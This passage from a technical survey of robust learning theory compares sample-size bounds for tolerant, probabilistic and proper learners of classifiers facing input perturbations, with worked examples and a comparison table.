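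RERM on V can rebuild each voter from about v training examples, so roughly v·T examples determine the final classifier. The compression bound from the introduction then gives a sample size of order

v·d·log(1 + 1/γ)/ε,

up to further logarithms. The agnostic setting works as in the 2019 method, with V in place of U, and ε becomes ε².

The dual VC dimension v* does not appear in the tolerant bound. In the 2019 method, the vote must be right at every altered point, and the number of voters needed for this depends on v*. The tolerant vote may be wrong on a tiny part of each ball, because smoothing removes the remaining errors.

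This learner is still awkward to use because it outputs a smoothed vote of hundreds of members of H and has to run boosting on the finite collection of points that replaces the balls. That collection has on the order of (3Km)² points, which is about 10^15 for d = 10, γ = 1 and m = 10,000, ignoring constants.

Another compression scheme comes from online learning. The method in *Beyond Worst-Case Online Classification* (2025) runs an online learner through the training examples repeatedly, in order. Whenever the learner is not robustly correct on an example, the method feeds it a point it misclassifies and adds the example to a list. It stops after a full pass without a mistake. The list determines the final classifier. If some member of H is correct on the larger balls, the online learner makes at most a fixed number k of mistakes, so the list has at most k examples.

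### One run of RERM, then smoothing

Three years after the first paper, Ashtiani and colleagues found a much simpler method, RERM-and-smooth, with nearly the same bound. It runs RERM once, with V(x) as the perturbation set, and smooths the resulting classifier ĥ over balls of radius γr.

The class that no proper learner can learn shows why smoothing matters. Each h_B fails only at its isolated private points. These points have no volume, so they never change the majority vote, and smoothing turns every h_B into the classifier that outputs +1 everywhere, which has robust error 0.

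For a general class, the proof compares three losses. It places a finite set C(x) inside each V(x) and shows that, for every h in H and every distribution,

R_U(smoothed h) ≤ R_C(h) ≤ R_V(h),

where R_C counts an error when h mislabels some point of C(x). The inequality on the right is immediate, because C(x) is a subset of V(x).

The inequality on the left needs C(x) to be an η-net, meaning that if a member of H gives some label to at least a fraction η of V(x), it gives that label to at least one point of C(x). Standard VC theory guarantees a net of order v/η points, up to a logarithm, because a random sample of that size is a net with positive probability. Let η = 1/(3K), and suppose the smoothed classifier errs at some z in U(x). Then h mislabels at least half of the ball of radius γr around z. That ball fills a fraction 1/K of V(x), so h mislabels at least a fraction 1/(2K) of V(x),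 which is more than η. Therefore h mislabels at least one point of C(x).

The finite sets make learning possible because the loss class for perturbation sets of at most k points has dimension of order v·log k. Here k is about 3Kv, so

log k ≈ log v + d·log(1 + 1/γ),

up to a constant. In the tolerantly realizable setting, ĥ makes no errors on any V(x_i) in the sample, so it makes none on any C(x_i) either. Uniform convergence for C gives R_C(ĥ) ≤ ε from about v·log k/ε examples, and the chain gives R_U(smoothed ĥ) ≤ ε.

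The learner does not need to construct the net. It checks ĥ on all of V(x_i), and a classifier that is correct on a whole ball is correct on every net inside it. The net is needed only to show that success on the sample carries over to new inputs. Success on all of V may not carry over, because the loss class for V may have infinite dimension. RERM may return a classifier with many isolated errors on new balls, but most of them lie outside the net and do not affect the smoothed classifier.

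For the agnostic setting, Ashtiani and colleagues describe a variant that runs RERM on the net points, so the learner has to know the net after all. The chain of inequalities shows that this is unnecessary. Let h* be the member of H with the lowest R_V, and let a superscript S mark an error measured on the sample. For a large enough sample,

R_C(ĥ) ≤ R_C^S(ĥ) + ε ≤ R_V^S(ĥ) + ε ≤ R_V^S(h*) + ε ≤ R_V(h*) + 2ε.

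The first step follows from uniform convergence for the finite sets. The second holds because C(x) lies inside V(x), and the third because ĥ has the fewest errors on V in the sample. The last step holds because h* is a fixed classifier, so its sample error is close to its true error by the law of large numbers. The smoothed ĥ then has robust error at most R_V(H) + 2ε at radius r, so the original method also works in the agnostic setting, with about v·log k/ε² examples.

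### Rounding to a grid

RERM-and-discretize, from the same 2025 paper, replaces the vote over a ball with a single evaluation of ĥ. It fixes a grid such that every input is within γr of some grid point. RERM then uses only the grid points inside each V(x_i), and the final classifier gives each input the label that ĥ gives to the nearest grid point.

The same chain of inequalities holds if C(x) now denotes the grid points in V(x) and rounding replaces smoothing. If the rounded classifier errs at z in U(x), then ĥ mislabels the grid point c nearest to z. The distance from x to z is at most r and the distance from z to c is at most γr, so c is within (1+γ)r of x and therefore belongs to C(x). This argument uses no volumes or nets and covers both the realizable and agnostic settings.

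In ordinary Euclidean distance a spacing of 2γr/√d is fine enough, because the centre of a grid cell is then exactly γr from its corners. Each V(x) contains at most about ((1 + 1/γ)·√d)^d grid points, so

log k ≈ d·(log(1 + 1/γ) + ½·log d).

Ashtiani and colleagues count it as a slight gain that the bound for RERM-and-discretize has no log v term. But it has a (d/2)·log d term instead, which is larger than log v unless the VC dimension v exceeds d^(d/2). That threshold is 100,000 for d = 10 and unrealistically large in higher dimensions. According to the bounds, RERM-and-smooth therefore needs fewer examples in most cases. RERM-and-discretize is much faster at prediction time because it evaluates ĥ only once for each input.

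### The bounds side by side

The table leaves out constants, the terms in δ and some logarithms. The last column gives the factor that multiplies v when d = 10, γ = 0.1, v = 10 and ε = δ = 0.05. Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved their bound for regular classes, in which every point lies in some ball of a single label, and measured tolerance as a distance. The table converts their bound to balls of radius r.

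| Learner | Source | Setting | Examples needed | Output | Factor on v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturb-and-smooth | Ashtiani and colleagues, 2022 | Realizable | v·(1 + 1/γ)^d/ε | One smoothed classifier | 26 billion |
| Compression | Ashtiani and colleagues, 2022 | Both | v·d·log(1 + 1/γ)/ε, or /ε² if agnostic | Smoothed vote | 24 |
| Tolerant RERM, regular classes only | Bhattacharjee and colleagues | Agnostic | v·d·log(d/(εγδ))/ε² | Member of H | 113 |
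| RERM-and-smooth | Ashtiani and colleagues, 2025 | Both | v·(log v + d·log(1 + 1/γ))/ε, or /ε² if agnostic | One smoothed classifier | 26 |
| RERM-and-discretize | Ashtiani and colleagues, 2025 | Both | v·d·(log(1 + 1/γ) + ½·log d)/ε, or /ε² if agnostic | One rounded classifier | 35 |
| Bagging, no tolerance | Montasser; Hanneke and Shaeiri | Both | v/ε, or /ε² if agnostic | Vote | 1 |

The factors are rough because the hidden constants differ from row to row, but the gap between the first row and the rest is far too large to come from the constants.

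Since R_U(H) ≤ R_V(H), a learner without tolerance also meets the tolerant guarantee, so the last row belongs in the table. This learner's bound contains neither d nor γ.

### What tolerance still offers

The remaining argument for tolerance is that it permits learners that keep a single member of H and a simple rule for computing labels from it. Ashtiani and colleagues call such learners "almost proper". The 2025 methods run RERM once to find that member, ĥ, whereas bagging runs it on the order of v* times and keeps every result. The smoothed or rounded classifier can differ from ĥ only at points within γr of a change in ĥ's label. Smoothing does not change a linear classifier, because a half-space fills more than half of a ball exactly when it contains the centre, so RERM-and-smooth is a proper learner for linear classifiers.

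The last step of smoothing or rounding cannot always be omitted. Ashtiani and colleagues prove that tolerance alone does not make proper learning possible, even for balls in Euclidean space and a class of VC dimension 1.

A single classifier may also need more data than a vote, since the bound for RERM-and-smooth grows with d and the bagging bound does not. Nobody has shown that the method needs the extra examples, and the dependence on d may come from the proof. The proof needs a net fine enough for all of V(x), which gives the factor (1 + 1/γ)^d. If covering U(x) were enough, the factor would be (1/γ)^d, which equals 1 at γ = 1. Ashtiani and colleagues asked in 2025 whether their techniques could remove d at γ = 1. Bagging removes d for every γ, but it outputs a vote, so it does not settle the question for a learner that smooths one RERM output.

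Neither 2025 method avoids the computation that RERM requires. The proofs assume that the learner finds the exact minimizer over V(x), and the proof for RERM-and-discretize also assumes that it checks every grid point in each ball. With neural networks, the natural approximation is adversarial training at the larger radius followed by smoothing or rounding at prediction time, which is close to what practitioners already do.

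Tolerance also simplifies learning from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. Ashtiani and colleagues go through every labelling of the unlabelled inputs that some member of H fits robustly on V, and run RERM on each to get a finite list of classifiers. They then run RERM over this list on the labelled examples and round the chosen classifier to the grid. The number of labels needed depends mainly on the size of the largest set of inputs for which H can produce every labelling while staying constant on each ball V(x). This size is at most v and can be much smaller. In the agnostic setting, the guarantee weakens to three times the benchmark error plus ε. Their algorithm avoids the complicated subroutines of an earlier one by Attias, Hanneke and Mansour, but going through all the labellings takes time exponential in the number of unlabelled inputs.

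## Allowing a small fraction of perturbations to fail

The worst-case and tolerant guarantees both count an input as an error if the classifier mislabels any point in U(x). *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) proposed counting an error only when the classifier mislabels more than a fraction ρ of random perturbations. This change applies to both the learner and the benchmark, whereas tolerance weakens only the benchmark.

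### Reasons to change the loss

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs. It also has to search for the worst perturbation of every training example, which for a neural network is a hard optimization problem with no guarantee of success. Robey and colleagues attribute both difficulties to a few rare perturbations. Earlier work had suggested that a network's adversarial errors lie in thin regions of very small volume. If so, a classifier may give up a lot of accuracy to remove errors that a random perturbation would almost never cause. Operations researchers have reasoned in the same way since the 1950s, when they began to write constraints that are allowed to fail with a small probability.

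Robey and colleagues also made an argument based on sample size, citing the 2019 theorem. Results on bagging have since weakened that argument, but only for learners that may output a vote among several predictors.

The case for allowing a small fraction of perturbations to fail depends on where the perturbations come from. An attacker searches for a classifier's weak spots, unlike sensor noise. Raman and colleagues call the weaker opponent a "lazy adversary", which draws one perturbation at random from a fixed distribution. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *PRBench* that many applications only need the risk of failure to stay below an acceptable level.

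### Two losses based on random perturbations

Fix a probability distribution over U(x) for each input x, such as the uniform distribution over a ball. For a classifier h and an example (x, y), let s be the probability that h mislabels a random point z drawn from this distribution:

s = P[h(z) ≠ y].

Average-case robustness uses s as the loss. The mean of s over the data is the expected error on randomly perturbed inputs, which people minimize whenever they train on randomly altered copies of their data. The ρ-probabilistic loss is 1 if s > ρ and 0 otherwise.

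Probabilistic and worst-case error can rank classifiers differently. Suppose one classifier fails on 1% of the perturbations of every input, and another fails on all perturbations of 1% of the inputs. Both have an average-case error of 1%. If up to 5% of each input's perturbations may fail (ρ = 0.05), the first has a probabilistic error of 0 and the second has 1%. Their worst-case errors are 100% and 1%, respectively.

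Consider thresholds again with r = 1, positive examples at 5 and 7, negative examples at 0 and 2, and uniform perturbations. If t lies in the interval around a positive example x, then h_t mislabels the part of the interval below t, so s = (t − x + 1)/2. At ρ = 0.1, the probabilistic loss on the example at 5 is zero for any t up to 4.2, and the loss on the example at 2 is zero for any t down to 2.8. The worst-case loss is zero on both only for 3 < t ≤ 4. In general, the ρ-probabilistic loss of a threshold at radius r is its worst-case loss at radius (1 − 2ρ)r, apart from ties at the endpoints.

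Neural networks train on continuous-valued losses such as cross-entropy, which grows as the network assigns less probability to the correct label. For these losses, Robey and colleagues replace the maximum over U(x) with the ρ-essential supremum, the smallest number u that the loss exceeds with probability at most ρ. With the 0–1 loss, u is 0 if s ≤ ρ and 1 otherwise, which recovers the definition above. In finance, the ρ-essential supremum is called value at risk.

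### The two ends of the scale

At ρ = 0 the loss is 1 whenever s > 0. This is the worst-case loss, except that failures with total probability zero do not count. For example, under uniform perturbations, every member of the 2019 class on which proper learners fail has loss 0 on all the positive centres.

Bungert, García Trillos and colleagues (2023), in *It begins with a boundary*, proved that the lowest error at ρ = 0 equals the lowest worst-case error if the learner may use any classifier and the perturbations are uniform over balls. However, a classifier that reaches the minimum at ρ = 0 may not reach the worst-case minimum. In their example, r = 1 and the data consist of a negative input at 0 with probability 2/5, a negative input at 0.9 with probability 1/5, and a positive input at 2.5 with probability 2/5. The balls around 0.9 and 2.5 overlap, so the lowest worst-case error is 1/5.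 A classifier that gives +1 between 1.5 and 3.5 and at the single point 0.9, and −1 everywhere else, also has error 1/5 at ρ = 0, because it errs only on the input at 0.9. Its worst-case error is 3/5, because an adversary can also move the input at 0 to 0.9. Minimizing the probabilistic loss for smaller and smaller ρ therefore may not lead to a solution of the worst-case problem. Bungert and colleagues remove the discrepancy by drawing some of the perturbations from the data distribution, which gives the point 0.9 positive probability.

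At ρ = 1/2, an input counts as an error if h mislabels more than half of its perturbations, which means that h smoothed over U(x) mislabels x. For a linear classifier, the majority label is the label at the centre, so this is the ordinary loss. For other classifiers the two can differ, because the loss depends on how much of U(x) h mislabels, not on whether h mislabels x itself. For example, a thin region that h mislabels can extend from far away to x, yet fill so little of the ball that the loss is 0. No choice of ρ makes the original loss equal the ordinary one for all classifiers.

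Bungert and colleagues correct this by counting an error if h mislabels x or s > ρ. The corrected error is the ordinary error plus the probability that h labels x correctly but fails on more than a fraction ρ of its perturbations. As ρ approaches 1, the second term vanishes, leaving the ordinary error.

Robey and colleagues state that ρ = 1/2 recovers the average case if the perturbation distribution is symmetric, but symmetric perturbations do not make the losses symmetric. For example, if h fails on 30% of a ball, the average-case loss is 0.3 and the loss at ρ = 1/2 is 0.

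### Interpolating with norms

Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, had already proposed another scale. They raise the loss to a power q, average it over the perturbations, and take the q-th root:

(E[loss^q])^(1/q).

At q = 1 the norm is the average loss over the perturbations. As q grows, the largest losses dominate, and for a smooth loss the limit is the maximum over the perturbation set. Suppose the loss is 10 on 1% of the perturbations and 0.1 on the rest. The norm is 0.2 for q = 1, 6.3 for q = 10 and 9.5 for q = 100. The ρ-essential supremum takes only two values, 10 for ρ below 0.01 and 0.1 for ρ of at least 0.01.

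If a classifier fails on a share s of the perturbations, the norm of its 0–1 loss is s^(1/q). The table compares the losses for such a classifier.

| Failing share s | Average case | Norm, q = 10 | Probabilistic, ρ = 0.1 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, but one isolated failure | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.63 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.74 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.85 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.95 | 1 | 1 |

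An engineer can set ρ directly from a requirement such as "at most one perturbation in a thousand may fail". Robey and colleagues point out that q has no such interpretation. However, the probabilistic loss changes only when s crosses ρ. If ρ = 0.1, reducing s from 0.09 to 0, or from 0.9 to 0.11, leaves the loss unchanged, whereas the norm decreases with every reduction in s.

Norms are also hard to compute, because for large q nearly all of the average comes from rare perturbations with high loss, which a random sample usually misses. Rice and colleagues use path sampling instead. Let A(t) be the average of loss^t over the perturbations. The derivative of log A(t) is the mean log loss under a distribution that weights each perturbation by its loss to the power t. Integrating this derivative from 0 to q and dividing by q gives the logarithm of the norm. They therefore draw one perturbation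 from this distribution at each of many evenly spaced values of t between 0 and q, and estimate the norm by the geometric mean of the losses.

Rice and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour images, with an ordinarily trained network. At q = 100, a plain average over 500 random perturbations gave an estimated norm of 1.15, while path sampling with 500 gradient steps gave 2.72. Both estimates tend to be too low, so the higher one is better. Training with the method takes many gradient steps per example at every update, 50 in their experiments on handwritten digits. They left open how best to estimate the norm while training large networks.

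### The accuracy cost in a Gaussian model

Robey and colleagues prove that using the probabilistic loss can reduce accuracy much less than using the worst-case loss. In their model, the label is +1 or −1, and x is normally distributed with mean μ for positive examples and −μ for negative ones, and variance 1 in each of the d coordinates. Perturbations are uniform over a Euclidean ball of radius r < ‖μ‖, and H contains the linear classifiers. For 0 < ρ < 1/2, the lowest probabilistic error in H exceeds the lowest ordinary error by an amount of order 1/√d. At ρ = 0, the gap does not shrink with d.

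The proof uses the fact that the boundary of a linear classifier cuts a cap off the ball around x, and the classifier fails exactly on that cap. Let r_ρ be the distance from the centre of the ball to a cap that holds a share ρ of its volume. Then s ≤ ρ exactly when x lies on the correct side of the boundary, at least r_ρ away from it. So the probabilistic loss at radius r is the worst-case loss at the smaller radius r_ρ, just as it was for thresholds. This radius falls from r at ρ = 0 to 0 at ρ = 1/2.

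If both labels are equally likely, the best boundary passes through the origin at a right angle to μ. The signed distance from a correctly labelled example to this boundary would be at least r_ρ for a robust one, and over the data this distance is normal with mean ‖μ‖ and variance 1. Writing Φ for the standard normal distribution function, the errors are

Φ(−‖μ‖) in ordinary learning,
Φ(r_ρ − ‖μ‖) under the probabilistic loss, and
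Φ(r − ‖μ‖) in the worst case.

It remains to find r_ρ. In high dimensions nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to its surface, and any single coordinate of a random point there is nearly normal with standard deviation r/√d. Hence

r_ρ ≈ c_ρ · r/√d,

where c_ρ is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability ρ, about 2.33 for ρ = 0.01. With ‖μ‖ = 2 and r = 1, the ordinary error is 2.3% and the worst-case error is 15.9%, whatever the dimension. The probabilistic error at ρ = 0.01 is about 3.9% for d = 100 and 2.5% for d = 3,072.

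Accuracy is easier to achieve here because the guarantee is weak. At d = 3,072, r_ρ is about 4% of r, so a linear classifier can resist 99% of random perturbations of length up to r by resisting worst-case perturbations of only about 4% of that length.

The 1/√d rate also requires r and ‖μ‖ to stay fixed as d grows. In their experiments, Robey and colleagues instead let every pixel change by up to a fixed amount b. A random perturbation then shifts x along a typical direction by an amount with standard deviation b/√3, which does not shrink with d. The adversary can shift x by as much as b√d, so the probabilistic loss still reduces accuracy far less than the worst-case loss, but the reduction no longer vanishes as d grows unless the classes also move apart. For linear regression with squared loss and a Euclidean ball, they also prove a gap of order 1/√d.

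### Sample size for specially built classes

Their other theorem concerns the number of examples. For any ρ₀ between 0 and 1/2, they construct a class for which the lowest error on the sample comes within ε of the lowest true error after about

log₂(1/ρ₀)/ε² examples at ρ = 0, and
1/ε² examples for ρ from ρ₀ to just below 1 − ρ₀.

The second figure is the same as for ordinary learning with this class, whose VC dimension is 1.

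The construction takes the 2019 class, with one member h_B for each subset B of n = ⌈log₂(1/ρ₀)⌉ + 1 centres, and expands the private points into regions. Each region has positive probability of at most ρ₀/n. For ρ₀ = 0.01, this gives 8 centres, 256 members, and regions that each take up at most 0.125% of a ball.

At ρ = 0 any region counts as a failure, however small, so the loss class shatters all n centres as before. This is where log₂(1/ρ₀) comes from. For ρ ≥ ρ₀ the regions do not affect the loss, because each h_B has at most n of them and together they cover at most a fraction ρ₀ of any ball. Every positive example therefore has loss 0 and every negative example has loss 1, whichever h_B the learner picks.

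This theorem is weaker than it sounds. The class has to be chosen after ρ₀, and the relaxation reduces the number of examples needed by a factor of about 8 at ρ₀ = 0.01 and 21 at ρ₀ = 10⁻⁶. The relaxed problem is easy because all members of the class have the same loss, so a learner can return any of them without looking at the data. The worst-case problem is also easy, because a learner can always return the classifier that gives +1 everywhere (the case where B is empty). Under uniform perturbations, no other member of the class ever has a lower robust error. Only a learner such as RERM needs the extra examples, because it may choose a different member that fails only on centres missing from the sample.

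The result also holds only for classes built this way, since Raman and colleagues found other classes that no proper learner can learn under the ρ-probabilistic loss.

### Training on the tail average

Gradient descent cannot minimize the probabilistic loss directly, because the loss is flat except for its jump at ρ. The ρ-essential supremum of a continuous loss is also awkward to optimize, so Robey and colleagues replace it with the average loss over the worst fraction ρ of perturbations, known in finance as the conditional value at risk. This average is at least as large as the ρ-essential supremum, because every loss in that fraction is at least as large as the cutoff where the fraction begins. It is also the tightest convex upper bound on the ρ-essential supremum.

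With the 0–1 loss, Bungert and colleagues show that the tail average equals min(s/ρ, 1). At ρ = 0.1, a classifier that fails on 5% of the perturbations has a tail average of 0.5, although its probabilistic loss is 0. The tail average has no jump at s = ρ, and it decreases with every reduction of s below ρ. It also behaves more cleanly at the endpoints than the probabilistic loss, since it equals the average-case loss at ρ = 1 and approaches the essential supremum as ρ goes to 0.

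A formula by Rockafellar and Uryasev turns the tail average into a minimization over a single number α:

tail average = min over α of ( α + E[max(loss − α, 0)]/ρ ).

The best α is the cutoff itself, and the second term adds the average excess over it. Suppose that ρ = 0.1 and that, of 20 sampled perturbations, one has a loss of 3, one has a loss of 1 and the other eighteen have a loss of 0.2. The tail consists of the two largest losses, whose average is 2. With α = 0.2, the excesses are 2.8 and 0.8, and the formula also gives 0.2 + (2.8 + 0.8)/(0.1 · 20) = 2.

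The training algorithm keeps one α for each example in the current batch and alternates between two kinds of update:

1. Draw M random perturbations of each example and compute their losses. Move α by a gradient step, where the gradient is 1 minus the number of losses at or above α divided by ρM. Repeat this T times with fresh perturbations.
2. Update the network with the gradient of max(loss − α, 0)/ρ, averaged over the perturbations and the batch. Only perturbations with a loss above α contribute.

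The search over α is a convex problem in one variable for every network, whereas adversarial training searches over thousands of pixel values with no guarantee of convexity. Updating the network is still non-convex. Bungert and colleagues implement their correction by taking the larger of the tail average and the loss at x, which requires only a small change to the algorithm.

Robey and colleagues used M = 20 sampled perturbations and a step size of 1 for α, and found little benefit in more than 10 inner steps. These settings work poorly for small ρ. At ρ = 0.01, ρM is 0.2, so the tail holds less than one sampled perturbation. If a single loss out of 20 exceeds α, the gradient with respect to α is 1 − 1/0.2 = −4, and α rises by 4. It then falls by 1 per step, and the example contributes nothing to the network's update while α is above all the sampled losses. This may explain why they found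 training unstable at small ρ.

They also found that larger values of ρ tended to give more probabilistic robustness, and they searched values up to 4, even though ρ has no meaning as a fraction above 1. When ρ > 1, the gradient with respect to α is always positive, so α keeps falling. Once α is below every loss, the update is the average over random perturbations divided by ρ, which amounts to average-case training with a smaller step.

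### Cost per update

With M = 20, the tail-average method needs more network passes than adversarial training with 10 search steps, although Robey and colleagues present it as requiring considerably less computation. Adversarial training uses 10 forward and 10 backward passes per example to find a perturbation, and one of each to update the network, for a total of 22. With T = 10, the tail-average method uses 200 forward passes to fit α and 20 backward passes for the update, for a total of 220. Even with T = 1 it needs 40. Its passes are easier to run in parallel, because the 20 perturbations are independent, while each search step of an adversarial attack has to wait for the one before.

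Zhang and colleagues timed the methods on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, a mid-sized image network. One pass over the training images took 61 seconds with the tail average, 30 seconds with adversarial training and 3 seconds with ordinary training. Training on a single random perturbation per image also took 3 seconds, so the tail average is slow because it has to estimate the tail, not because it uses random perturbations.

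Some newer methods modify adversarial training to target probabilistic robustness. The slowest method in the same comparison, at 160 seconds, runs several attacks on each image and trains on the failure surrounded by the largest region of other failures. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) gives extreme outliers less weight in the adversarial objective.

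## When a learner judged on the worst case can stay inside the class

Bagged votes and smoothed classifiers usually lie outside H. For some classes, including the 2019 class, the learner must output a classifier outside H. The members of the 2019 class are unusual, though, because each errs only at isolated points of its own. Whether the learner can stay inside a familiar class, such as the linear classifiers, depends on a small detail of the class.

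### Linear classifiers that pass near the origin

Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved their negative result for linear classifiers whose boundary passes within a distance W of the origin. The smallest case of the construction has three inputs in the plane. With W = 1, every boundary in the class crosses the circle of radius 1.9 around the origin, and the side labelled +1 always contains an arc of at least 116°. The circle is divided into three arcs of 120°, each input has one arc as its perturbation set, and all three inputs are labelled −1. No classifier in the class is robust on all three inputs, because each one labels part of the circle +1. But if the boundary touches the unit circle at the point nearest the middle of an arc, with +1 on the side away from the origin, the classifier gives +1 only inside that arc, so it fails on one input and is robust on the other two.

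Suppose the data distribution gives probability 1/2 to each of two of the three inputs, and the learner does not know which two. One example reveals one of them. The learner's classifier must fail on at least one of the three inputs, so it does best to fail on one it has not seen. That input has probability 1/2 of being the other one in the distribution, in which case the robust error is 1/2. The average error is therefore 1/4, as in the 2019 theorem.

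The general construction has 3m inputs and one piece for every set of m of them, so a classifier that gives +1 inside a single piece fails on m inputs. The pieces lie on a sphere of radius (1+β)W, for some small β. A boundary that touches the inner sphere of radius W cuts off a cap whose points all lie within W·√(2β(1+β)) of its centre. The proof picks cap centres on the outer sphere, always more than twice this distance apart, until no more fit. It then assigns each point of the sphere to the nearest centre, so every piece contains a whole cap. As β shrinks, the number of pieces grows without limit.

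These pieces become extremely small. For m = 10 there are 30,045,015 of them, and each U(x) consists of 10,015,005. In the plane, the outer circle can then exceed W by only about 5 parts in 10^15. Spheres with different β do not meet, so a single choice of U can include one sphere for every m and make every proper learner fail at every sample size.

The bound W is essential because without it a classifier could place its boundary far away and label the whole circle −1, which would make it robust on every input.

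### The projection number

The projection number measures whether a class contains a member of this kind. *Proper Learning, Helly Number, and an Optimal SVM Bound* (Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues, 2020) introduced it to study proper learners without an adversary. The projection number k_p is the smallest integer k ≥ 2 such that, for any finite collection of members of H voting together, with repeats allowed, some member of H agrees with the majority at every point where fewer than a fraction 1/k of the voters dissent. If no k works, the projection number is infinite.

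Thresholds have k_p = 2 because the majority of several thresholds is itself a threshold. Linear classifiers in d dimensions have k_p = d + 2, for roughly the following reason. Suppose no linear classifier matches the majority vote on all the points where fewer than a fraction 1/(d+2) of the voters dissent. Then, by convex geometry, there are d + 2 of those points on which no linear classifier matches the majority. But the dissenters at these d + 2 points together make up less than all of the voters, so at least one voter agrees with the majority on all of them. That voter is a linear classifier, which is a contradiction.

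A simple class with an infinite projection number contains, for each natural number, the classifier that gives +1 to that number and −1 to all others. If N different members vote, at most one of them gives +1 at any point, yet no member gives −1 everywhere. Since N can be arbitrarily large, no finite k works. Bousquet and colleagues point out that adding the constant −1 classifier reduces the projection number to 2.

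Bounded linear classifiers have the same gap in dimension two and above. For each of several disjoint pieces of the sphere, take a classifier that gives +1 only inside that piece. At most one of these classifiers gives +1 at any point of the sphere, so a member of the class that followed the majority would have to give −1 on the whole sphere. No bounded linear classifier does this, however many pieces there are, so the projection number is infinite. The unbounded class does contain such a classifier.

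Hanneke and Shaeiri proved in 2026 that a finite projection number is enough for proper robust learning. In the realizable setting, for every choice of perturbation sets, a proper learner needs about

(k_p·v·log k_p + log(1/δ))/ε

examples. Bousquet and colleagues had the weaker figure k_p²·(v·log k_p + log(1/δ))/ε, and only for ordinary learning.

The learner runs RERM on every subset of the sample, as in binomial bagging, and outputs a member of H that agrees with the vote wherever fewer than 1/k_p of the voters dissent. Suppose this member errs at some point z of a left-out example. At least a fraction 1/k_p of the voters trained without the example must then err at z, since otherwise the majority would be right there and the chosen member would agree with it. The counting proof for bagging needed half of the voters to err at each witness. With the smaller fraction τ = 1/k_p, the same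 two counts give

2^(τq/4) ≤ (4/τ)·(eq/v)^v,

where q is the number of left-out examples on which the learner fails. For linear classifiers in the plane, v = 3 and k_p = 4, so q is at most 485 however large the sample is. The bagged vote itself makes at most 121 mistakes by the earlier inequality. With 100,000 examples, the bounds on the expected robust error are about 0.5% for the proper learner and 0.12% for the vote.

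The bagging learner gets a high-probability guarantee by taking a majority vote over classifiers trained on different parts of the sample, but that vote would again fall outside H. Hanneke and Shaeiri instead draw about log(1/δ) of the projected classifiers and keep the one with the fewest robust errors on fresh examples.

So the class of all linear classifiers has a proper robust learner for every U, including the contrived sets for which proper learning of the bounded class fails. Plain RERM has no such guarantee on the larger class, because that class also contains the classifiers that fail on m inputs, and RERM may return one of them whenever it fits the sample. The better learner multiplies v by k_p·log k_p, which is about 30 for d = 10 and about 25,000 for d = 3,072. This factor is unnecessary for balls of a fixed radius, where RERM already learns linear classifiers from about d/ε²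 examples.

An infinite projection number does far less harm in ordinary learning. Any ERM needs at most about (v·log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε examples, so staying in the class increases the sample size by at most a logarithmic factor. Bousquet and colleagues show that for some classes every proper learner does need this extra factor, with an argument based partly on the 2019 proof. The harm is smaller because, without an adversary, a wrong prediction at one point adds only that point's probability to the error. In the construction with linear classifiers, one wrong point lies in the perturbation sets of m inputs, so it adds the probability of all m, which can be half of the distribution.

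### Tolerance alone is not enough

The result for bounded linear classifiers needed unusual perturbation sets, but proper learners can fail despite tolerance even when the sets are ordinary balls. Ashtiani and colleagues showed in 2025 that for every radius r, input dimension d and bound g, there is a class of VC dimension 1 that no proper learner can learn tolerantly for any γ between 0 and g. This holds even when some member of the class has zero robust error at radius (1+γ)r.

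Their class modifies the one from 2019. Place n centres on a line, more than 2(1+g)r apart, and give each subset B of the centres its own prime number p. The classifier h_B gives −1 to the points

x + r/p, x + r/p², x + r/p³, …

for every centre x in B, and +1 to everything else, including the centres. If p = 2, for example, the wrong points lie at distances r/2, r/4, r/8 and so on from each centre in B. Powers of different primes are never equal, so no two members give −1 to the same point, and the VC dimension is 1.

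Every ball around a centre contains some points of its private sequence. The robust loss of h_B on a centre is therefore the same at radius (1+γ)r, at radius r and at a thousandth of r. It is 1 if the centre belongs to B and 0 otherwise, so tolerance doesn't help the learner. For one fixed pair of radii, a single private point inside the smaller ball would have been enough. But if that point were at distance s from the centre, the loss there would be 0 at any radius below s. Using sequences lets the same class work for all smaller radii too.

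The rest of the proof uses the counting argument from 2019. It restricts the class to the members that fail at exactly n/2 centres and takes the distribution to be uniform over n/2 centres with label +1. After n/4 examples, a proper learner's robust error is at least 1/3 on average over the choice of those centres.

Ashtiani and colleagues get one class that works for every sample size n by placing a copy of the construction in a separate interval for each n. Their short argument omits a step from the 2019 proof, in which the members of each copy mislabel the centres of all the other copies. With that step included, the VC dimension is still 1 and the theorem holds.

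Smoothing removes these errors, as it did in the 2019 class, because a sequence of points has zero volume even when it is infinite. It would still remove them if each wrong point were widened into a short interval, as long as the intervals filled less than half of every ball of radius γr.

Rounding to a grid works for a different reason. On the line, with γ = 0.1, about 11 grid points fall in each ball of radius (1+γ)r. No two members err at the same point, so with n = 20 centres, at most about 220 of the 184,756 members err at one or more of these grid points. After rounding, the rest equal the constant +1 on the balls. The learner only has to avoid the few members that err, and a modest sample is enough for that.

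### Regular classes

Tolerance fails because of errors that have no volume, so a natural remedy is to exclude such errors from H. Bhattacharjee and colleagues call a class α-regular if, for every member h and every point x, there is a ball of radius α that contains x, though not necessarily at its centre, and on which h gives every point the same label. A class is regular if it is α-regular for some α > 0.

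Linear classifiers are α-regular for every α, because a ball of any size fits on either side of a flat boundary and can touch the boundary at any point. A classifier that gives +1 inside a disc of radius R and −1 outside is α-regular for α up to R. More generally, a classifier with a smooth boundary is regular if every point within some fixed distance of the boundary has a unique nearest point on it.

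Regions with sharp corners violate the condition. No ball inside a square reaches its corners, so the class of rectangles is not regular for any α. The same is true of most decision trees and of ReLU networks, whose boundaries are flat pieces that meet at angles.

For regular classes, Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved that a proper tolerant learner exists for arbitrary perturbation sets. They measure tolerance as a distance γ, and U^s(x) denotes the set of all points within distance s of U(x). Their method, TolRERM, draws a random distance s between εδγ/7 and γ, runs RERM once with the sets U^s, and outputs the result ĥ without smoothing. If D is the largest diameter of any U(x), it needs about

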